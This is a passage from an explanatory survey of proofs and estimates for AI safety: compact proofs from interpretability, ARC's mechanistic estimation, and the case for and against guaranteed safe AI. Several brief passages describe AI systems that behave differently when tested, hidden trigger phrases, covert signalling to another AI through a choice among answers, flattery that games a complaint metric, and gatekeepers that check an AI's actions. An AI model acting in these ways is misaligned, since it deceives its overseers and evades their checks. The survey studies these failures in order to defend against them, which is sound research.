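Researchers have also applied barrier functions to language models. A model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, changes with every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. One can treat these changes as a trajectory. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns safety constraints on the hidden state and uses barrier functions to adjust it during generation. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) filters the text instead. A second network scores what the model has written so far, and the filter blocks tokens that would lower the score too quickly.

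This approach guarantees that the hidden state stays on the side of the surface that the learned function labels as safe, provided the adjustment enforces the barrier condition at every step. The text could still be harmful, because the function may have learned the wrong boundary. Testing whether the method blocks harmful text therefore requires experiments, such as counting how often attacks still succeed. The unsafe set for the car that follows a line is defined by a simple inequality, d > 5 or d < −5, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmful text.

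## Proofs and estimates that use a network's internal structure

A pendulum's energy allows a short safety proof because it summarizes how the pendulum works. The pendulum gains speed as it loses height and loses speed as it gains height, and friction only reduces its total energy. The verifiers in the earlier sections have no such summary of a network, so they may have to split the problem into a huge number of cases. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm it carries out. If the algorithm is simple, a proof that uses it might need far fewer cases.

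Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained each one from different random weights to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention layer, no ReLU neurons and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are correct on 99.92 per cent of all possible lists.

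### How the transformers pick the largest number

An attention layer divides its attention among the numbers in the list, in shares that add up to 1. Each number contributes to the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller, and it mainly raises its own score. For the list 63, 62, 61, 60, the shares are about 71, 21, 6 and 2 per cent, so 63 gets the highest score. Repeating the second-largest number makes the task harder, but in the list 63, 62, 62, 62, 63 still gets 53 per cent of the attention.

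A proof also has to bound all the smaller effects in the trained models that this description leaves out. A number's position slightly changes its share and its contribution. The last number in the list also affects the scores through a path that bypasses the attention layer. For numbers below about 7, the highest score doesn't reliably go to the number itself, although only about 0.01 per cent of lists consist entirely of such numbers.

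### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number. The theorem, which the researchers prove once by hand, is that for any model with this design, the number never exceeds that model's true accuracy. Running the program on a model's weights therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. If the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, the bound is low but still valid. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

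The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million lists. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

A second program uses the way attention combines numbers. If we ignore position, a wrong answer beats the right one only if a certain sum is positive, with one term for each number in the list. For the list 50, 20, 30, 10, twice this sum equals the sum for 50, 20, 20, 10 plus the sum for 50, 30, 30, 10, so a wrong answer that loses on both of those lists also loses on the original. The program therefore only has to examine lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It allows for position by assuming the least favourable order. There are about 64³ such combinations, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It proves an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent in about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than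 brute force.

Both programs run quickly on a modern computer, so the reduction in computation matters mainly for larger problems. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64, and there are more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers. The computation needed for the cubic proof grows only as the square of the list's length.

The other 100 of the 102 strategies are shorter still. They examine only pairs of numbers, so they must bound parts of the calculation separately and add the bounds, which can lose a lot of information. For example, if y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1, the minimum of 10y + (−10y + z) is −1, but minimising the two parts separately gives 0 and −11, for a total of −11. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of x − x for the same reason. To reduce this loss, the program first averages the second part over z, which gives −10y, and moves that average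 into the first part. The parts are then 0 and z, and their separate minimums add up to the correct −1.

Some strategies also simplify the attention scores. These scores form a matrix in which each row corresponds to a possible last number and lists the score of each of the other numbers. The 64 rows are nearly identical, so the program can replace the whole matrix with one pattern and bound the remainder. The table shows the results for some of the strategies, averaged over the 151 models.

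| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with averages moved | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Pairs of numbers, with one attention pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | 2²² | 28.4% |

Understanding the mechanism makes the proofs shorter. Gross and colleagues count the quantities left to calculate in each proof after assuming the mechanism: about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shortest proofs. But the shortest proofs establish much less, and even the best of them guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy. The bounds were tighter for models whose attention tables were closer to a single pattern, so the tightness of a bound can also measure how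 well a proposed explanation fits a model.

### Errors that nobody can explain

A proof must allow for the worst case of anything an explanation leaves out. Suppose the explanation leaves out 100 small errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the size of their total is typically 0.1 or less. Without a proof that they cancel, we can only guarantee that the total is between −1 and 1.

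In the transformers, the table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Approximating the whole table with one pattern leaves a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee. The wrapping effect similarly inflates enclosures, but solvers can reduce it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the leftover errors in a network don't build up from layer to layer.

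This is a serious obstacle to using the method on larger networks, which have many layers with ReLU or similar neurons between them. Even for one-layer models, the researchers did not find a much shorter way to check that the models copy the number they attend to. They suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with a guarantee about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, has since pursued that alternative.

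### What random tests can establish

An estimate is a weaker goal than a proof because it only has to be close to the true value. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs.

Random tests give an upper bound on a network's failure rate with a known level of confidence. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N for large N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After N tests with no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Establishing a rate below 10⁻⁹ at this confidence takes about three billion tests without a failure, which would take one machine about 95 years at one test per second.

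This bound requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but the tests must come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. A network that can recognise a test might also behave differently when it isn't being tested. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* raises this problem for highly intelligent systems, which may not be fooled by situations that researchers set up to tempt them.

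### Estimates from structure

Knowing the structure of a calculation can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the output directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas testing each condition separately gives a rough estimate with about a million runs per condition.

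The estimate depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If one secret phrase triggered all three, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Without assumptions about how the conditions are related, an enclosure would have to run from 0 to 10⁻⁶.

A smaller example shows how an explanation can correct an estimate. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each independently true with probability 1/2, and a circuit checks whether "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" both hold. Each pair has probability 1/4, and multiplying the two gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both pairs and so they are not independent. An estimator given the explanation "x₂ appears twice" can get the right answer without running the circuit.

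ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if researchers derive it from a network's structure instead of inferring it from sample runs. ARC has no formal definition, but its main rule is never to assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones already seen. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs. Sampling would estimate its average output as 1. If a rough analysis suggests an average of 0 and nobody has explained the test results, a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2¹⁰⁰, the average if the circuit outputs 1 on only those 100 of its 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. If the circuit does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation that the estimator could use.

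### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. If it is true, every network design has a mechanistic estimator that takes the weights, a short explanation of their structure and a computing budget. The estimator's mean squared error would be no larger than that of sampling with about the same budget.

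The explanation could contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC asks for accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because a short explanation can't contain a separate answer to each one. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and humans don't need to be able to understand it.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a second version of the conjecture says that an algorithm can build the explanation by following the network's training, in time proportional to the training time. If building the explanation takes as long as training, the total time doubles.

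In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a stronger conjecture had failed. The mean squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit, like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always makes this sum finite, which requires it to be slightly better than sampling. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and the researchers verified it in Lean. The counterexample applies to a version of the problem that counts only how often the estimator looks up values of a random function, but they think the main version of the conjecture is very likely false too.

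The stronger conjecture would have provided a precise test for good estimators, so AI systems could have searched for them without a definition of "mechanistic". The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues describe it as only a small reason to doubt the principle. They also found estimators that beat sampling in this way for some problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that solve a random logic puzzle. These puzzles are related to the 3-SAT puzzles that make verification hard, but an estimator that works well on average over random puzzles can still fail on a specially constructed one.

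### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed method estimates the average output of a network without running it on any input. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with a known distribution of inputs and calculate an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. They describe each distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulants are means, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution, or bell curve.

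The network g(x) = ReLU(|x| − 1), where |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is small enough to work through. If x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the exact average of g is 0.1666.

- The first layer computes |x|, which has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.363. If we treat it as a normal distribution with that mean and variance, the average of g comes out as 0.1528.
- The true distribution of |x| is lopsided, with a longer tail on the right. Its third cumulant, which measures this, is 0.218. The first correction for it adds 0.0126, which brings the estimate to 0.1655.

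Sampling would take about 90,000 runs to reach a typical error this small. One good result could be luck, though, so ARC judges its methods by average error over many networks.

Like cumulant propagation, a rigorous solver alternates between calculating and simplifying. The solver simplifies by replacing each set of states with a larger set that contains it, so its bounds can be too wide but never too narrow. Cumulant propagation replaces each distribution with a simpler one that resembles it, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

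The method suits wide networks with random weights. The input to each neuron is a sum of many nearly unrelated terms, so its distribution is close to normal and a few cumulants describe it well. Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to order K, and the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 0.06 at a width of 256, so dropping its higher powers adds little error. But a neuron's variance is around 1 and its powers don't shrink, so the algorithm has to treat repeated neurons separately. Without that step and a related correction, the error stops falling as the network gets wider.

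Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling. The theorem covers very wide networks with polynomial activation functions, and it averages the error over random weights. It doesn't give the width required, so they also measured the gain in ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, their best algorithms had about a thousandth of sampling's error for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's. With eight, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

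A public contest has confirmed that depth is a problem. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, explains that a neuron's average activation has no closed form, so even the reference answers come from many samples. The first main phase used networks with a width of 256 and 32 layers, and allowed any method. The best entries were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to a width of 1,024 and 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

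### Rare events

Sampling works worst when the event is rare. If an event has a probability of one in a million and we take 5,695 samples, we will almost certainly see no cases and estimate the probability as zero. If we happen to see one, the estimate will be about 176 times too high. Sampling has a higher mean squared error than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N, where N is the number of samples.

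Wu and colleagues tested their method on this problem by estimating how often a neuron's input exceeds 3 in random networks of width 256. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the method had a typical error below 30 per cent for probabilities around two in a million. It remained better than sampling and three other methods down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million.

These results matter for training as well as testing. Ordinary training also relies on samples, so it can miss rare events. If an event has a probability of one in ten million, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a million training samples won't include it, in which case the network gets no signal to avoid it. Gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the event's probability could reduce that probability even if the event never happened during training.

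In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by following the gradient of their estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the method has been shown to be accurate only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

### Trained networks

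Training can create relationships among many neurons that low-order cumulants miss. For example, a combination of ten neurons might matter a great deal even though every pair among them looks unrelated. ARC compares its results so far, which cover networks before training, to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC doesn't have one yet. By November 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

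Trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. The simplest member takes two numbers, so the correct output is the position of the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten parameters, and is wrong on about one input in 13,000.

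Researchers at ARC explained this network completely. Its output is linear on each of six regions of the plane, and they checked each one. In two of them, the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000. This difference accounts for the error rate. The analysis also led them to a version that is always right. Its two hidden neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and it subtracts one from the other to compare the inputs exactly.

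The next network the researchers studied takes three numbers as input, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. It has too many regions to check one by one efficiently, so they used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the work. Their estimate of the network's accuracy was about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, and they believe they more or less understand the network.

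ARC's researchers have not produced a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling for a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the second-last input, and others compute the largest number with one input left out. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and nobody has found a simple description of them. The researchers built a network by hand that finds the second-largest number from ten such leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time, but it doesn't explain how the trained network works. As in the compact proofs, they lack a way to handle the errors in their approximate descriptions. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

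The accuracy of such a network is easy to estimate by sampling, since 10,000 runs give it to within about 0.4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the probability of a very rare error this way takes too many runs to be practical, and mechanistic methods can't yet estimate it reliably for trained networks. Some researchers doubt that full explanations are the best goal. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards more immediate safety problems.

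### Accuracy for one network and accuracy on average

Proofs, random tests and mechanistic estimates can all produce a claim such as "the failure rate is below one in a million", but the claim means something different in each case.

| Method | What it establishes about the network at hand | Where chance comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure or compact proof | The true value is within the bounds | Nowhere |
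| N random tests without a failure | The failure rate is below 3/N, with 95% confidence | In the choice of tests |
| Cumulant propagation | No proved bound | In the choice of random weights |

If a method's mean squared error over random networks is ε², at most 1 per cent of the networks can have an error above 10ε, because otherwise those networks alone would push the average above ε². We can't tell from the average which networks these are, and the error on any one of them could be much larger than 10ε.

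We can choose random tests after the network is fixed, so a supplier can't pick a network to suit them. But if an estimator is only guaranteed to be accurate on average over networks, a supplier could look for a network on which its estimate is badly wrong. Training can also find such a network by accident. If we adjust a network to lower its estimated probability of a catastrophe, we may lower the true probability, or we may find weights for which the estimate is too low. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore says that the plan needs an estimator that stays accurate when a network is trained to lower its estimates.

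The explanations also differ from certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which we can check without trusting whoever found them. ARC doesn't require its estimators to check the explanations they receive. For example, a training process might try many random networks and keep one with an unusually high failure rate. Someone who watched the process could report the high failure rate, but there might be no short proof of it from the weights, in which case the estimator would have to trust the report.

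For some safety work, estimates only need to be accurate on average. A developer could use a mechanistic estimate to search for dangerous behaviour, then run the network on suspicious inputs to check them. The estimate could also guide training, provided other tests check that the network has actually improved. In both cases a wrong estimate could waste effort or miss a problem, but nobody has to treat it as a guarantee.

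Access to a network's weights is not enough to certify it if the supplier is untrusted. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does when it runs. If a supplier scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it. A customer who received only the finished weights would have to trust the supplier's record or ask for a proof.

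## Whether a proof about a model certifies safety in the world

The proof that a damped pendulum settles down is about the equation θ″ = −sin θ − 0.1θ′. It applies to a real pendulum only if the equation describes that pendulum well enough. Supporters of safety certificates for advanced AI hope to take the same step from mathematics to the world, for systems that are far more complicated and have people around them. If we build their argument on the example of differential equations, it has four premises:

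1. We can prove how a system behaves without solving its equations.
2. We can state the safety we want as a behaviour of that kind.
3. The system has enough structure for someone to find a proof, or designers can give it that structure.
4. The mathematical description of the surroundings is close enough to reality for the proof to carry over.

The energy argument for a spring and Tucker's proof about the Lorenz equations establish the first premise. Each of the other premises can fail on its own. A proof does not guarantee safety in the world if the equations are wrong, or if the model is accurate but the definition of harm omits the harm that occurs.

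### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known proposal requires a developer to supply the last three premises. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

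The guarantee can be a probability. For example, a specification for a self-driving car might require the chance of a fatal crash to stay below one in a million per year. The world model can also include its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to choose the acceptable risk collectively. They argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee for a powerful system, because an adversary may find an input that the testers missed, and a deceptive system may recognise that it is being tested.

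They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, which is different from how easy it is to build. The table gives three levels for each.

| Component | Low | Intermediate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification | 1: a panel of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
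| Verifier | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier that reaches at least level 8, where it can quantify after a finite time how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where this bound is zero. The barrier certificates and enclosures of earlier sections reach level 9. But a level-9 proof about a black-box simulator only establishes how the system behaves in the simulator. Bak and Tran's analysis of aircraft collision avoidance used a rigorous verifier and a precise specification, but its world model assumed that the sensors are perfect and the other aircraft never turns.

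Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had earlier proposed building systems whose safety can be proved from the hardware up. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the plan, it starts with simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a way to reveal tampering. These parts are combined into larger systems, whose proofs rely on the proofs for the parts. The hardware matters because attackers have used it to break into formally verified systems. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next, which proofs about the software do not cover.

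Designing for proof also avoids the limits set by the undecidability theorems, because a designer needs only one system that does the job and has a proof, and can discard any design if no proof is found. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace neural networks with conventional code where possible, either written by AI or extracted from a trained network. Their modest near-term examples are a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

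### Defining harm

Harmful text is much harder to define than the unsafe states of a pendulum or a car. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so defining harm would require a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

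When a system optimises a measurable substitute for a goal, the substitute tends to fail. This is known as Goodhart's law. For example, the number of complaints may be a fair guide to how much harm a chatbot does, but a chatbot trained to minimise complaints may learn to flatter people or talk them out of complaining.

Harm to other systems is hard to specify even in software, where engineers know every bit of the program. A proof can establish that a program never writes outside its own memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it never damages another computer is harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in a remote database server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe the bug or include the code of every machine the program might contact. The specification could instead forbid the program to affect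 anything outside itself, but that would make most programs useless.

Supporters reply that the specification can often be much narrower than "no harm". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every possible image, but a collision is easy to define. Specifying the safety of the whole car can therefore be simpler than specifying the correctness of its vision system.

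The disagreement about DNA synthesisers depends on what must be proved. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal as a requirement to prove that the DNA is safe for humans, and says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. But a synthesiser that makes only sequences from an approved list doesn't need such a proof. A safety board judges the biology, and the verifier has to prove only that the machine can't make sequences that aren't on the list. This restricts researchers to sequences the board has already considered. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues also contains a more ambitious example, in which an AI agent verifies that a given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set bound, and the objection applies fully to that version.

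Even a provably correct answer may have effects that the specification doesn't cover. If a scheduling problem has a million equally good timetables, an AI system can convey about 20 bits of information by its choice of timetable, perhaps to another AI system. One suggested remedy is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Adding a rule, such as "choose the first in alphabetical order", can sometimes reduce many solutions to one, but it makes the proof harder.

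### Simulation and conservation

Critics also doubt that anyone can build the world model. To predict by simulation whether a new virus would harm people, we would have to follow it for years through a body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell of about two billion atoms. We would also lack the data to start such a simulation. Scientists at Google and elsewhere finished mapping a millionth of a human brain in 2024, and the map takes up 1,400 terabytes. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would need more than a billion terabytes. On this view, any proof about an AI system in the physical world will cover only a rough approximation of that world for a short time.

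The standard reply is that simulation is only one way to prove something about a model. For example, the frictionless spring x″ = −x has constant energy, so we can limit how far it moves without computing its motion. This argument also needs less data than a simulation, because we only need an upper limit on the energy, not the spring's position or speed.

Sceptics answer that complex systems built from neural networks are very unlikely to have anything as neat as a conserved energy. Supporters largely concede that we won't be able to predict such systems in detail, but think we can constrain them and prove that they stay within those constraints. They add that we can often distil what a large network does on a particular task into simple code with provable properties.

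Each side is right about a different premise. The spring example shows that a proof doesn't require a simulation, but the energy argument still requires the equation. If the equation omits a force, the limit on the distance can be wrong. The evidence from trained networks mostly favours the sceptics so far. Interpretability researchers used the structure of tiny transformers to shorten proofs about them, but the shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees. A network with 432 parameters still has no full explanation. The traffic and power-grid certificates show that systems with thousands of variables can be certified, though those systems had a convenient structure.

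Over-approximation is a middle option between a full simulation and an exact law. The model allows everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. Supporters give the example of testing whether a virus can infect people. Instead of simulating a body, they would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, looking for a pair that could let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and a few thousand surface proteins, this takes around 100,000 small calculations. If no pair works, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too.

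An over-approximation is sound only if it includes everything that could happen. For example, influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, so a check limited to surface proteins could miss this route. Biologists know about it and could add it to the model, but no calculation inside the model can prove that the list of routes is complete.

### Checking actions instead of weights

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing library that about a million developers use, likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. One objection is that model weights are completely intractable to reason about. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than any network in the 2026 verification competition.

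The main reply is to leave the network unverified and check each action it proposes. A gatekeeper is a small program between an AI system and the world. The system submits each action with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks the action if the proof fails its check. The network can be any size, because nobody has to analyse it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, so people would only have to understand those lines.

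For simple systems, the gatekeeper can do the calculation itself. Suppose a large network controls a car that can brake at 5 m/s², and a gatekeeper reviews its commands once a second. The gatekeeper allows a command only if the car would still be able to stop in time a second later. At 20 m/s, stopping takes 40 metres. If an obstacle is 65 metres away and the network commands a constant speed, the car will be 45 metres away after one second, so the gatekeeper allows the command. If it allowed the same command again, the car would be 25 metres away and unable to stop in time, so the gatekeeper brakes instead. The car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle, even though the network commanded it to maintain its speed.

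The proof covers only the next second, but it protects the car indefinitely because the gatekeeper always keeps a safe fallback available. A car can stop, but not every system has such an option. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and switching off a power station may cause the accident the operator wanted to avoid. A chatbot can always decline to answer, but its gatekeeper would need the missing definition of harm to determine when to decline.

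Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can replace general AI systems, because conventional code written by AI won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will still use networks for those tasks and will need another way to make them safe. Building AI systems that only answer questions doesn't help either, because anyone can repeatedly ask such a system for the best next action and carry it out. Supporters respond that AI can solve people's problems while accepting only formal problem statements and returning solutions with proofs. This would work well for designing a chip, but much economically valuable work, such as negotiating a contract or comforting a patient, has no formal problem statement.

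The prospects for finding proofs have improved since that exchange began. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues still hoped that AI would take over the highly skilled labour of formal verification. By 2026, AI systems were helping to prove major theorems about differential equations and finding stability and safety certificates. This progress makes the third premise more plausible for systems designed with proof in mind. It supports the second and fourth premises much less, because a machine that can prove theorems about any model must still be given the right model.

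### Margins for model error

Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the program, but not the parachute, the wind or the computer's transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

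Control engineers have long worked with equations they know are inexact. They choose a range of equations that should include the true one, and prove the property for every equation in that range. For example, Prajna's barrier certificates hold for every disturbance up to a stated size.

For the braking car, the certificate B = v²/10 − d assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s². At that deceleration, a car that starts braking 50 metres from an obstacle at 22 m/s needs 48.4 metres to stop. It still stops in time if the brakes are 3 per cent weaker than the model assumes, but not if they are 5 per cent weaker. A wet road can easily weaken braking by more than that. We can cover every deceleration a of at least 3 m/s² by using B = v²/6 − d instead. Its rate of change is v(1 − a/3), which is never positive when a is 3 or more. The wider guarantee reduces the permitted speed at 50 metres from 22.4 to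 17.3 m/s.

The energy proof for the frictionless spring has no margin for modelling error. Suppose the equation omits a force of 0.01 that always pushes in the direction of motion. Each half-swing then reaches 0.02 further than the last, so a swing of 5 grows to 10 after 250 half-swings and keeps growing, although the proof had limited it to 5 forever. With friction of 0.1 per unit of speed, the same force can't sustain a swing of more than about 0.13. The most quoted example of a proof without simulation can therefore fail because of a tiny modelling error, and damping makes proofs of this kind robust.

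Good models with generous safety margins have made engineering much safer without proofs about every atom. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge builders had many collapses to learn from, and the loads on a bridge don't depend on what the designer left out of the calculations.

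If the range might not include the truth, the guarantee becomes a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a system provably meets its specification for n steps in a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92 per cent for a day and practically zero for a year. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent for a year requires an ε of about 3 in 100 billion. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence by observation alone, we would have to watch the model make correct predictions every second for about 3,000 years. Engineers would need some other reason to trust the model, such as well-tested physics, or would have to renew the proof every few minutes or hours.

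Another safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup when they differ. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor checks that condition, so needing a monitor doesn't mean the guarantee isn't real, as one critic complains. But the monitor may detect an error too late. If a car approaches an obstacle on ice at 17.3 m/s, the monitor may not detect that the brakes deliver only 1 m/s² until the car starts to brake. With 50 metres left, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

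### Adversaries and people

A disturbance margin protects against an adversary as well as against the weather, provided that the adversary can't exceed the margin. But an adversary can do far more with the same force. If the small push on the frictionless spring were in a random direction at each half-swing, the pushes would mostly cancel, and the reach would typically change by about 0.3 after 250 half-swings. An adversary who always pushed with the motion would change it by 5. Estimates based on typical disturbances are therefore a poor guide to the effect of deliberate ones.

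An adversary can also act outside the model, for example by feeding false readings to a sensor. The error probability ε is no longer a fixed property of the model, because the adversary is looking for cases where the model is wrong. The AI system itself may find such cases without any hostile intent. Suppose a model wrongly approves 100 plans out of a million. A plan picked at random is almost certainly not one of them, but a planner that picks the most profitable approved plan may well choose one, because ignoring a real danger often makes a plan look more profitable.

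People are difficult to model even when they are cooperative. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing the set of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them, without assigning probabilities. This is sound if the set is large enough, but it can leave the machine with very little it is allowed to do.

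Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 metre from a car's path and could step out at 2 m/s, reaching it in half a second. To be safe whatever the pedestrian does, the car must always be able either to stop before that spot or to pass it within half a second. At speed v, stopping takes v²/10 metres and the car covers v/2 metres in half a second, so v can't exceed 5 m/s. If the pedestrian stands 10 centimetres from the path, the limit is 0.5 m/s. Accounting for the car's length would lower both limits. No city could run its traffic at such speeds, so a practical model has to assume that people usually stay on the pavement, and the guarantee doesn't hold when someone steps into the road.

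Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could only be a serious danger if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that the world is predictable enough for good models to exist. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker can succeed with much less complete knowledge of the world than a defender needs. A burglar can try windows until one opens, while a proof that the house is secure has to cover every window.

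The second reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this has only moved the problem "around a bit", since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. That effort would be better spent on asking directly what could go wrong and why. With an explicit model, though, the proof shows exactly which assumptions the conclusion needs, and a monitor can check whether they hold. This is a real advantage over such an analysis for a car's brakes, where the assumption is a number, but a small one if the assumption is that a learned simulator of society is accurate.

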